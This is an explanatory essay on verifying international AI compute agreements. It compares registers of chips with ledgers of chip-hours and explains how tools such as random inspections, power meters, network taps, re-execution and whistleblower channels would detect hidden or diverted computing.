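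Both studies concern export controls, where a verifier needs to know whether a chip sold to one country has ended up in another. In an agreement between two countries that both lawfully own many chips, the verifier also needs to know whether chips have moved across town. Moving 5,000 chips to a building 30 km away would lengthen a signal's round trip by at most about 0.3 milliseconds in optical fibre, which ordinary variation in network traffic could hide. The operator of a secret cluster might keep it disconnected from outside networks, in which case signal-delay checks would reveal that the chips had stopped replying. But chips also stop replying when they break or are switched off, so an inspector would have to go and look.

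### Licences that run out

Offline licensing makes a stolen chip useless even if nobody finds it. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) lets it run at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. The verifier issues each licence for a limited period and signs it cryptographically, and the chip checks the signature before accepting it. If the verifier finds a violation or cannot locate the chip, it withholds the next licence, and the chip slows down or stops. The licence is a small file, so the operator can load it without connecting the chip to the internet.

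The licence period limits how much computing a thief can do with stolen chips. With 30-day licences, 5,000 newly licensed chips could do at most 150,000 chip-days of secret work, or about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is five times the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. To keep the secret work below that limit, the licences would have to expire in less than six days.

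A rival state that could withhold licences could disable a country's entire AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the inspected party uses a small, known set of machines to issue licences to its own chips. The verifier would monitor those machines' communications and learn of every renewal, but could not refuse one.

Resistance to remote shutdown is strong even within the United States. Nvidia says it wants no kill switches in its chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, does not call for kill switches either, as CAIS Action Fund notes in its defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*.

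The bigger technical problem is that the owner has physical access to the chip and can attack the mechanism. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in one year in its own and AMD's security technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

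Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure built-in controls would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years if inspectors were already tracking them, so licensing would first depend on a good register.

### How many chips inspectors must check

Inspectors do not need to check every chip in the register. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. Suppose that a share *m* of the registered chips is missing. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each one is in its place with probability 1 − *m*, so the probability that *n* checks all miss the loss is

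**(1 − m)<sup>n</sup>**

For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, this must be no more than 5%, which takes roughly 3/*m* checks.

| Share missing | Missing chips in a fleet of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 (298 give 94.996%) |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 3,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing, so a theft of a given size is harder to notice in a larger fleet. If 5,000 chips disappeared from a fleet of a million, inspectors would need about 600 checks, instead of the 59 needed for a fleet of 100,000. Random checks are also poor at finding very small losses. Scher and colleagues' draft allows up to 16 chips in an unmonitored cluster. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 17 chips had left a fleet of 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 16,000 chips, roughly a sixth of the fleet.

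The chance of detecting a theft grows with each visit, because a stolen chip stays missing. If inspectors make 59 checks per visit, they have a 45% chance of noticing a 1% loss at the first visit and a 97% chance of noticing it by the sixth. With monthly visits, however, the sixth comes after about half a year, and 1,000 stolen chips would perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month.

These figures assume that the inspector picks serial numbers from the register, because a random sample of the chips in the racks would never include a missing one. The figures also assume that the checks are independent. H100 servers commonly hold eight chips, and a thief would probably take whole servers, so checking all eight chips in one server reveals little more than checking one. The inspector should therefore check chips from 59 different servers.

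Each check must also be accurate. If half the missing chips have dummies or forged identifiers good enough to fool the inspector, detection takes twice as many checks, or about 600 for a 1% loss. Honest mistakes can also cause false alarms. If clerical errors make 0.1% of the register's entries wrong, 299 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification and then sample the suspect site more heavily.

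An operator can also defeat the calculation by moving chips between sites. Unique identifiers prevent the simplest trick, borrowing chips from another declared site for the day, because the borrowed chips have the wrong numbers. But an operator with enough warning could bring back the chips the inspector asked to see. Inspectors therefore need to arrive soon after naming the chips, and nobody should be able to move any in the meantime. An unannounced delivery would itself violate the draft treaty's rule on transfers.

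Finally, a sample from the register cannot reveal chips that never entered it, so the sampling formula cannot estimate how many might have been smuggled or concealed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a register covering most chips would be hard to evade by spreading a training run over many small sites, because that is less efficient and so takes more hardware in total. But it adds that newer methods can combine different types of chip in one run, so a cheat could add old, unregistered chips to newer ones and exceed a limit without the regulator noticing.

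### What a complete count leaves open

Even a perfect count would not reveal what the chips are doing. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. An American firm might be using it for cloud computing, or a middleman linked to China might control it as part of a cluster that trains models. A count would also miss a party that uses some of its declared chips' hours for unreported work, because every serial number would still match and every location check would still succeed.

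The best reply is that the verifier at least knows where these chips are and can insist on a shutdown. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, if the available methods cannot provide enough assurance that the chips are not doing forbidden work, the party must power them off, and inspectors or another approved method must continually verify that they stay off. The verifier does not have to prove a violation first. Checking that chips are off is much simpler than checking what they compute, since a hall of switched-off chips draws almost no power, and inspectors can confirm this without learning anything about the owner's models.

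However, a shutdown cannot undo work that the party has already finished, and Baker and colleagues, who would reserve such pauses for emergencies, warn of a high economic cost. The rule also means that, under a treaty that restricts training, a verifier relying on counting alone would have to keep every large cluster switched off, because it would never have any assurance about how the chips were being used. Some states might accept that, but Scher and colleagues want existing AI services to continue, which would require the verifier to have evidence of what the chips are doing while they run.

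## The case for accounting for chip-hours

A flow ledger would supply that evidence. Many of the rules that states might want for AI need one because they restrict how chips are used, whoever owns them, and a party could break them without moving any chips. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test their most advanced models for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya that MIRI published in 2026, lists other rules that might require states to report AI systems during and after training, run only approved models, and prevent uses such as covert influence campaigns.

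If the register is reasonably complete, declared data centres also hold most of the computing power that a party could divert. An owner of 100,000 declared chips who used them all for secret work for ten days would gain a million chip-days, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would need 200 days to do as much. The declared site already needs power lines, cooling plant and staff for its lawful work, so the site itself would not look suspicious.

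### Renting chips instead of buying them

When export controls cover chips but not chip-hours, companies can get around them by renting. In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud service fell outside US export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent time on one in another country.

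The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents checked its sites with Singapore's police. Counting servers could expose such a diversion, but not rentals to Chinese companies, which the 2009 opinion appeared to permit.

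Congress has tried to close the gap. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and in mid-November ABC News still reported only the House vote. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In June two House members proposed a milder bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

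BIS acted on remote access without waiting for the Senate. An earlier rule in the Federal Register had already made some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A much broader rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

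Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

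The rule treats rented computing much more like shipped chips, which is how BIS (2026) presented it, but it still falls far short of a flow ledger. The licence applies to the chips, not the computing service, and Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old exemption without abolishing it. The threshold also limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not for how long. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s running all year would perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than nine times the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

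One exemption from such rules depends on what customers compute with the chips they rent. BIS does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers or social media users see. BIS expects data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns them, but a customer's identity doesn't reveal what it is computing.

### Hours explained by verified work

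To balance a flow ledger, a verifier has to convert declared work into hours. Baker and colleagues propose that trusted chips check whether the declared work is genuine, and that sensors outside the party's chips, such as power meters, help to check whether it adds up to everything the data centre did. The conversion follows from the identity that links chips and hours to operations:

**hours explained = verified operations ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600)**

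Suppose 100,000 chips run for 10 days, for a total of 24 million chip-hours. The party declares a single training run, and the verifier confirms that it took 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Each chip has a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so at 50% utilisation a chip-hour yields 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The run then accounts for 20 million chip-hours, and 4 million are missing. At 40% utilisation the run would have needed 25 million chip-hours, a million more than the fleet had. The verifier can therefore rule out 40% utilisation but not 41.7%, at which the run would use all 24 million chip-hours.

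| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Secret work they could hold at the same utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.7% | 24.0 million | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 22.2 million | 1.8 million | 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 50% | 20.0 million | 4.0 million | 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 55% | 18.2 million | 5.8 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

Each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to about 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of possible secret work. An error of little more than one point could therefore conceal a training run at the draft treaty's limit, even though the verifier knows the exact number of chips, length of the period and size of the declared run.

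Baker and colleagues set researchers the task of estimating the best utilisation that a given workload could achieve on a given cluster. If the verifier accepted the party's own figure, a cheat would report whatever utilisation made its declared work account for all its chip-hours. Using the best achievable figure means that declared work accounts for as few hours as possible, so a party gains nothing by claiming to be inefficient. The drawback is that honest operators whose software really is inefficient would also have hours to explain. If 50% were achievable and an honest party managed only 41.7%, it would have to account for 4 million hours in which it had done nothing wrong.

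Timing a sample of the declared work on trusted chips would help the verifier by showing how fast the code runs. But a small trusted cluster cannot reproduce all the delays that occur when 100,000 chips exchange results, so the sample would probably run at a higher utilisation than the real job. The verifier would need to model those delays, and errors in the model would limit how small a diversion the verifier could detect.

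### Operations inferred from power

A power meter provides an estimate that doesn't depend on the party's account of its own efficiency. Chips use more electricity when they calculate than when they wait, so the verifier can record a data centre's power use over time, add it up to get the energy, and convert that into operations:

**operations ≈ (energy used − energy the chips would use when idle) ÷ energy per operation**

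Continuing the example with round numbers, suppose that a chip draws 100 watts when idle and 600 when doing the declared training at 50% utilisation. The extra 500 watts produce 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP each second, so each operation takes a trillionth of a joule. Over the 10 days, the meters record 14.4 gigawatt-hours. The chips would have used 2.4 gigawatt-hours if idle. The other 12 gigawatt-hours are 4.32 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, enough for 4.32 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The verified run accounts for only 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which leaves 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP unexplained, the same gap as in the table's row for 50%.

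The meters are particularly good at exposing false claims of idleness. If the party says its chips were idle for the missing 4 million chip-hours, the meters should have recorded only 12.4 gigawatt-hours.

Electricity readings are less good at separating secret work from wasteful work. Moving data in and out of memory uses energy but adds no operations to the count, and the energy per operation also varies with the chip, number format and program. If the declared run needed 1.2 trillionths of a joule per operation, the same meter reading would correspond to 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and no computation would be missing. The verifier has replaced an assumption about utilisation with one about energy per operation. Having both estimates still makes cheating harder, because a false account of the declared work has to match both the electricity used and the time taken.

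### Matching physical signatures

The pattern of power use over time also contains information that the total doesn't. In training, chips repeat a similar cycle thousands of times: they calculate, exchange results and start again, and their power draw rises and falls with the cycle. Baker and colleagues therefore want methods for predicting a workload's physical signature as well as its utilisation. A verifier could compare the predicted pattern, or one recorded from a sample on trusted chips, with the pattern recorded in the data centre:

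**hours unexplained = hours the chips were busy − hours whose signature matches declared work**

If the signature of the declared run appears in 20 million of the 24 million chip-hours, and the chips were also busy in the other 4 million, the party has to explain what the chips were doing in those hours. This comparison avoids converting operations into hours, and it shows the verifier where and when to look. However, similar jobs have similar signatures, so a secret training run that used nearly the same code as the declared one might match just as well. An innocent change to the software might also prevent the declared run from matching.

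Baker and colleagues think engineers could add such sensors to existing data centres, a considerable advantage over waiting for new chips. They also list modelling utilisation and signatures among the unsolved research problems.

### Re-executing a sample

All of these calculations assume that the declared work took place. Re-execution tests this by repeating only parts of the job. Training makes a long series of small updates to a model, and developers save the model's state at intervals. The party first commits to the saved states, the data and the code, and the verifier then picks a stretch of the run at random. Trusted chips load the state from the start of the stretch, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the state saved at the end. A party that invented parts of its record would not know in advance which parts the verifier would test, and it is more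 likely to be caught as the verifier tests more stretches.

Chips round the results of their arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so an honest re-execution may not match exactly. The verifier has to tolerate small differences to avoid accusing honest parties, which gives a cheat some room to exploit. Cankaya points to Verde, a system that fixes the order of the operations and uses 32-bit numbers so that different Nvidia chips give identical results when they run a language model. The 32-bit format is slower on AI chips than the 16-bit format common in training.

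A successful re-execution proves only that the declared work is real. The same chips may have done something else as well.

### Taps, signed records and memory wiping

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable for examination. Banks, telephone companies and armed forces already use taps for other purposes. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to capture and time-stamp its trading traffic. In a data centre, a tap could record the requests to a group of AI servers and the answers from them. A tap on the cables between the chips would reveal more about the computation, but these cables carry far more data. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions of this approach would need new hardware next to the chips.

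A verifier also needs the party's account of what its servers were doing, in a form the party cannot rewrite after learning what the verifier will check. Cryptographic hashes make this possible. A hash is a short string computed from data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can practically recover the data from the hash or find different data that produces the same one. Once a party has handed over signed hashes of its records, any record it later changes will no longer match its hash.

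Proposals differ on which device should sign. In one of Baker and colleagues' options, security features inside the AI chips log traces of the chips' work for confidential analysis. This would give the clearest view of how the party uses its chips, but the verifier would have to trust chips that it might not have made, and the party might have to replace those that were not secure enough. Cankaya would not rely on the chips. Researchers have demonstrated sabotage that alters the chemical treatment of the silicon but not the circuit's layout, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect it. Arms control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

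Memory wiping targets secret work that leaves little trace in network traffic. Such work needs memory for its model and intermediate results. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it under a time limit. The server cannot compress random data to make room for something else. If it has kept a secret model in memory, some of the random data must be missing or stored elsewhere, and the answers will be wrong or late.

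Working memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond, another server's memory in one or two microseconds, and one of the fastest data-centre disks in about three. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing, so the verifier may have to disconnect the servers from one another first.

Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. A half-hour wipe every day would use about 2% of the available chip-hours, or about half a million of the 24 million in the example above. The ledger would have to list these as verification time.

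### How the MIRI design combines them

Cankaya's system separates collecting evidence from evaluating it. The taps are simple devices that record everything, and more complicated computers later examine a random sample. The process for a single request to an AI model runs as follows.

1. The request enters a monitored group of servers through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way.
2. The tap computes hashes of all the traffic and sends out only the hashes. Both the verifier and the inspected party store them, and the party recomputes them to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
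3. The party keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that states what each series of hashes represents.
4. At any later time, the verifier can choose some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them.
5. The party feeds the data into isolated computers inside its own data centre. These check the data against the hashes and the manifest, and re-execute the declared computation.
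6. The computers examine whether the work was training or inference, whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was lawful. They release a verdict only if they agree on it.

If the party can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-executed computation gives a different answer, the cause could be a lie, a technical fault or work other than the party declared, and the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya wants them to agree beforehand on a procedure for doing so. Otherwise, a cheat could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, and a verifier that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

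The resulting ledger is much more detailed than a total of operations. Cankaya expects that a model's total training FLOP, or the shares of computing spent on training and inference, would not be enough to catch secret development or use. A total is still what matters for a treaty that only caps the size of training runs, but a rule about approved models needs the detailed record, because an approved and an unapproved model can take the same number of operations.

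Detailed records also make the verifier less dependent on a single assumed utilisation. If the manifest records which servers ran which job and when, the verifier can examine a particular group of servers in a particular hour instead of applying one percentage to 24 million chip-hours. The verifier could still miss a secret job, since a slow job might produce the same traffic as a fast job that shares its chips with a secret one. Cankaya therefore keeps resource accounting and memory wiping as additional defences.

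The design currently suits inference better than training. When a few hundred chips run a finished model, nearly all the heavy traffic stays within the group, and the tap only has to handle requests, answers and files. A large training run connects many such groups, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the much busier cables inside it, probably by sampling the traffic. This is a serious gap because the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP applies to training.

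Other parts remain untested. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the traffic from requests and answers, but the actual traffic in and out of AI data centres is still an open question. Cankaya hopes to build the system from existing components within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%, but no one has yet built or attacked a complete version.

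Baker and colleagues describe methods that states could use in the meantime. Secret work in a declared data centre involves people who schedule the jobs, maintain the machines or use the results. A state could set up protected channels for whistleblowers, and a treaty could entitle inspectors to interview staff. Neither method needs new technology, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about the diversion, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

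### Overstated work and chips outside the ledger

A party can also try to deceive a flow ledger by padding real work so that it seems to account for more chip-hours than it needed. Re-execution alone may not reveal this, because the padded work still produces the declared result. Baker and colleagues therefore call for tests that detect code and data designed to defeat re-execution checks. They also discuss how to account for compute when a workload duplicates operations, which engineers sometimes do for legitimate reasons. Crediting work only at the best achievable efficiency removes much of the incentive to pad it.

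Cankaya's system also deters cheating through the risk of later detection. The hashes remain valid as long as the party stores the data behind them, so a verifier can re-examine old records with better software. A cheat would have to defeat both the tests that exist at the time and any that researchers invent later. Cankaya argues that a party that wants to stay in the agreement must therefore avoid exposure every time.

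Checks inside a monitored data centre cannot reveal chips that are somewhere else. Cankaya's design starts with servers that already have taps on their cables and guards at the door, and it leaves the secure installation of the equipment for separate work. The balance also depends on an accurate chip count, since the 24 million available hours are 100,000 chips multiplied by 240 hours. If the building actually held 105,000 chips, the ledger could balance and still omit 1.2 million chip-hours. Accounting for use and tracking chips therefore do different jobs, and the register is still needed even when the flow ledger works.

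### Keeping secrets from the verifier

The most serious political objection to a flow ledger is that declarations of use contain secrets. Re-executing a training run requires the model, the code and the training data, and re-executing an answer requires the customer's request. The verifier may work for a rival state with excellent hackers, and the owner of a stolen model cannot get it back.

Baker and colleagues' solution is to use trusted clusters, small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. The inspected party's data go into the cluster, which runs the test and outputs only the verdict. Because the verifier tests only a sample, the cluster can be far smaller than the data centre it checks. Cankaya would put it inside the inspected party's building and thinks three server racks might be enough, which both sides could guard much more strictly than an entire data centre.

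A guarded room doesn't help if the other side has compromised the computers inside it. Cankaya would therefore use at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and nothing leaves until their outputs match. The verifier sends questions in through a one-way optical link. Verdicts go out through the inspected party's own equipment. To remove any message hidden in the signal, this equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and can vary the timing. Both sides receive a copy of everything that leaves.

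Some information could still leak. A malicious computer could choose whether to disagree with the others, and that choice would pass one bit to the verifier. Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter and would have the two sides agree on how many such disagreements they will tolerate. The three sets of computers must also not share a weakness, so they need different designs, software and suppliers. That is hard to arrange when one company fabricates almost all advanced processors.

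To address the supply problem, Cankaya proposes letting ordinary AI chips do the heavy calculation while a much simpler device, secured by the side relying on it, controls them and compares the results. The AI chips receive the inputs but not the party's declared answer, so they cannot produce a matching result without doing the calculation. States would still have to build the clusters, which Baker and colleagues list among the infrastructure that verification needs but does not yet have.

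## The case for keeping both ledgers

A party that wants to cheat will choose the method it thinks inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors count chips carefully but know little about how the chips are used, the party will leave every chip in place and use some of the chip-hours without reporting them. If inspectors track use closely but have a poor register of chips, it will run its secret work on chips they don't know about. Keeping both ledgers makes each one harder to evade.

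### The weakest check

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is only about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest check. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of noticing that 5,000 chips are missing, but only a 30% chance of noticing that a party has skimmed the hours those chips would have supplied. A party that wants to avoid detection will skim, so the regime's chance of catching it is 30%. Raising the chance of detecting missing chips to 99% would not change that, but raising the chance of detecting skimmed hours to 60% would double it.

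This rule of thumb assumes that the party knows the odds, but Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of the tests secret so that the party can't be sure of them. It also assumes that both kinds of cheating are equally practical. A hidden data centre needs a building, a power supply and staff, so a state without a suitable site might skim even if skimming were riskier. The two ledgers therefore don't need to be equally good, but a near-perfect ledger of one kind is of little use without the other.

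### Splitting a diversion between the ledgers

A party could also combine the two methods. Suppose the largest diversion an agreement can tolerate, L, is 450,000 chip-days over 90 days, which is what 5,000 chips supply. If the verifier ignores any loss smaller than L on either ledger, the party can remove just under 5,000 chips and also divert just under 450,000 unreported chip-days from the rest. It gains almost 2L, or about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while the loss on each ledger stays below the level at which the verifier would act.

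Baker and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for each check, such as half the overall one. With limits of 2,500 chips and 225,000 chip-days, the most the party can take by both routes together is again L.

Halving the detection limit is much easier for the stock ledger than for the flow ledger. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, inspectors need 59 random checks for a 95% chance of noticing that 5,000 are missing, and 119 checks for the same chance of noticing 2,500. Under the formula that nuclear inspectors use for material balances, a verifier that wants to notice a 2.5% loss of chip-hours as reliably as a 5% loss must cut its measurement error from about 1.5% to about 0.76%. But the two limits do not have to be equal, as long as they add up to L. With 598 checks, inspectors could lower the stock limit to 500 chips, and the flow ledger would then only have to detect a loss of 4.5%.

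With real checks, the chance of detection rises gradually with the size of the loss, so splitting a loss changes the odds more gradually than it would if detection became certain at a fixed limit. Suppose each ledger has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of L. A party that takes L by one route has a 5% chance of escaping. If it takes half by each route, 59 random checks miss the 2,500 chips 22% of the time, and the balance of chip-hours misses the other half 50% of the time. If the two checks fail independently, the party has about an 11% chance of escaping both. Splitting roughly doubles its chance of escaping, though it would still probably be caught. Baker and colleagues point out that a split can be either more or less likely to succeed, depending on how good the checks are and how often their failures coincide.

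### One balance for both ledgers

The two ledgers meet in a single equation:

**declared chips × hours = hours explained + hours verified idle + hours unexplained**

The stock ledger supplies the left side of the equation. If chips arrive or leave during the period, it has to record how many hours each one was present. The flow ledger divides those hours among the three terms on the right. For example, 100,000 chips supply 24 million chip-hours in ten days. If verified work used 20 million and the verifier confirms that chips were idle for 3 million, the party still has to account for 1 million.

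Scher and Thiergart would have the verifier first locate the chips and set aside facilities that could not support a large training run. Each remaining data centre would then have to show that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise notes that checks on chip use are only as effective as the monitoring system's coverage of the total stock.

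Chips that do no work are the balance's main weakness. Any large operator has some chips that are spare, broken, in transit or switched off. The stock ledger lists these chips and the flow ledger records no work for them, so comparing the two may not reveal an error in either. If a party lists 3,000 chips as spares but runs them at a hidden site, the register still contains 100,000 chips, the use accounts show 720,000 idle chip-hours over ten days, and the balance closes. At 40% utilisation, those hours amount to slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

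The verifier therefore needs evidence that a chip is idle, and the evidence differs with the reason:

- **Spare.** Inspectors can count the chips in a storeroom and seal the door.
- **Switched off.** A meter on the server's power supply can show that it draws nothing. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.
- **Broken.** A chip that fails a test today may work after a repair, hence the draft treaty's rule on certified destruction. Harack and colleagues would also bring inspectors back when an operator replaces failed hardware.
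- **In transit.** The draft treaty requires notice of a transfer, but chips can make a detour on the way. If 1,000 chips spend an extra 30 days at a hidden site, they too can perform about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The verifier has to compare the arrival time with how long the journey should have taken.

Linking the ledgers can also save inspectors a lot of work. If sensors or signed records show that a particular chip is working in its declared server, nobody needs to look for it. Suppose 95,000 of 100,000 chips are working and the verifier has such evidence for each of them. A thief hiding the absence of 500 chips must then list them among the 5,000 idle ones. Inspectors would need 598 random checks across the whole fleet, where 0.5% of chips are missing, to have a 95% chance of finding the theft, but only 29 within the idle group, where 10% are missing. This saving depends on evidence for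 individual chips, because a meter that covers a whole rack might not reveal that a few of its chips are gone.

The balance omits unregistered chips inside a declared building. To find them, Baker and colleagues would borrow a practice from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors compare a facility with its design, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms.

### Which tools detect which diversion

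The table rates the main tools against each of the two diversions. A tool "catches" a diversion if it can reveal it directly when working as designed. It "helps" if it narrows the search, supports another tool, or can reveal the diversion only by luck.

| Tool | Missing chips | Unreported chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Register with random inspections | Catches | Blind |
| Chain of custody from the factory | Catches, for new chips | Blind |
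| Location checks by signal delay | Helps | Blind |
| Licences that expire | Helps, by limiting what stolen chips can do | Blind, unless renewal requires proof of lawful use |
| Satellite images | Helps, by finding suspicious buildings | Blind |
| Seals and cameras | Helps | Helps, by protecting meters and taps |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with re-execution | Helps, if a chip listed as running draws no power | Catches, if the diversion exceeds the margin of error |
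| Network taps, with re-execution | Blind | Catches, if the taps cover enough of the traffic |
| Re-execution alone | Blind | Helps, by exposing invented work |
| Memory wiping | Blind | Helps |
| Whistleblower programmes | Helps | Helps |
| Interviews with staff | Helps | Helps |
| National intelligence | Helps | Helps |

The tools that catch one diversion mostly do little about the other.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) assesses ten methods for detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. It finds none of them foolproof and recommends combining several so that one method covers another's gaps. This works only if the methods have different gaps. A register, a chain of custody and satellite images support one another in detecting missing chips, but even together they cannot reveal skimmed hours. A visit to a data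 centre may also serve only one of the ledgers, since Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity before a visit could reveal unauthorised training.

### People who would know

Diverting chips and diverting chip-hours both require accomplices, so methods that rely on people can help detect either. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. Koopmanschap and Barten list them only as ways to find hidden capacity. Five of the eight proposals they compare include whistleblower protection. Baker and colleagues would use whistleblowers and interviews in every part of verification, and they list the staff likely to know about each kind of violation.

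Some people would know about the secret work whether it used a hidden cluster or skimmed chip-hours, including the researchers and engineers who do it or alter a lawful project to hide it, the officials who order it, and the specialists who defeat the monitoring equipment. The staff who manage or oversee the cluster would also know about skimming. A hidden cluster involves more kinds of people: those who design, build, maintain and guard it, supply its chips and electricity, and handle its purchasing, finances and legal work. People-based methods are therefore probably better at finding missing chips than skimmed hours.

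A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 10% if 10 people know, 39% if 50 know, and 94% if 287 know, which is the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4. A state would choose loyal people and watch them, so the true chance per person could be far below 1%. Baker and colleagues also warn that secret projects may need fewer people as AI systems take over engineering work.

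A whistleblower must be able to reach the verifier without the employer knowing. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. If every visit lasts equally long, the employer cannot tell who reported something. During the visit, employees could use a computer that both sides supervise to read the declarations about their own work, and say whether the declarations are true. An engineer who knows nothing about a secret project may still notice that a declared training run took less time than the company claims.

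Money can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US programme for reporting securities violations, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds received $83 million. To discourage false accusations, the verifier could pay only for reports it can confirm independently.

Interviews can expose conspirators who do not want to talk, because they all have to tell the same false story. National intelligence agencies can also work without the suspected party's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But other countries may find secret intelligence hard to check.

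People-based methods help most where the technical checks are weak. If they have a 40% chance of exposing either diversion, independently of the other checks, the chance of catching a skim in the earlier example rises from 30% to 58%, while the chance of noticing missing chips rises only from 90% to 94%.

### Which rules need which ledger

Not every agreement needs both ledgers. Baker and colleagues identify which checks a verifier could skip under narrower rules, and the table extends their analysis to a full halt.

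| Rule | Stock ledger | Flow ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the chips a party may own | Needed | Not needed |
| Duty to do certain work, such as running the model a company advertises | Not needed | Only a check that the declared work is genuine |
| Limit on the size of training runs | Needed | Needed |
| Rule about which models a party may run, or how | Needed | Needed, in more detail |
| Full halt, with all large clusters switched off | Needed | Only a check that the chips stay off |

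Rules that forbid something need the most checking. A company can prove that it ran a particular model by producing evidence of the run, but to show that it never ran a forbidden one, it has to account for every chip and everything those chips could have done.

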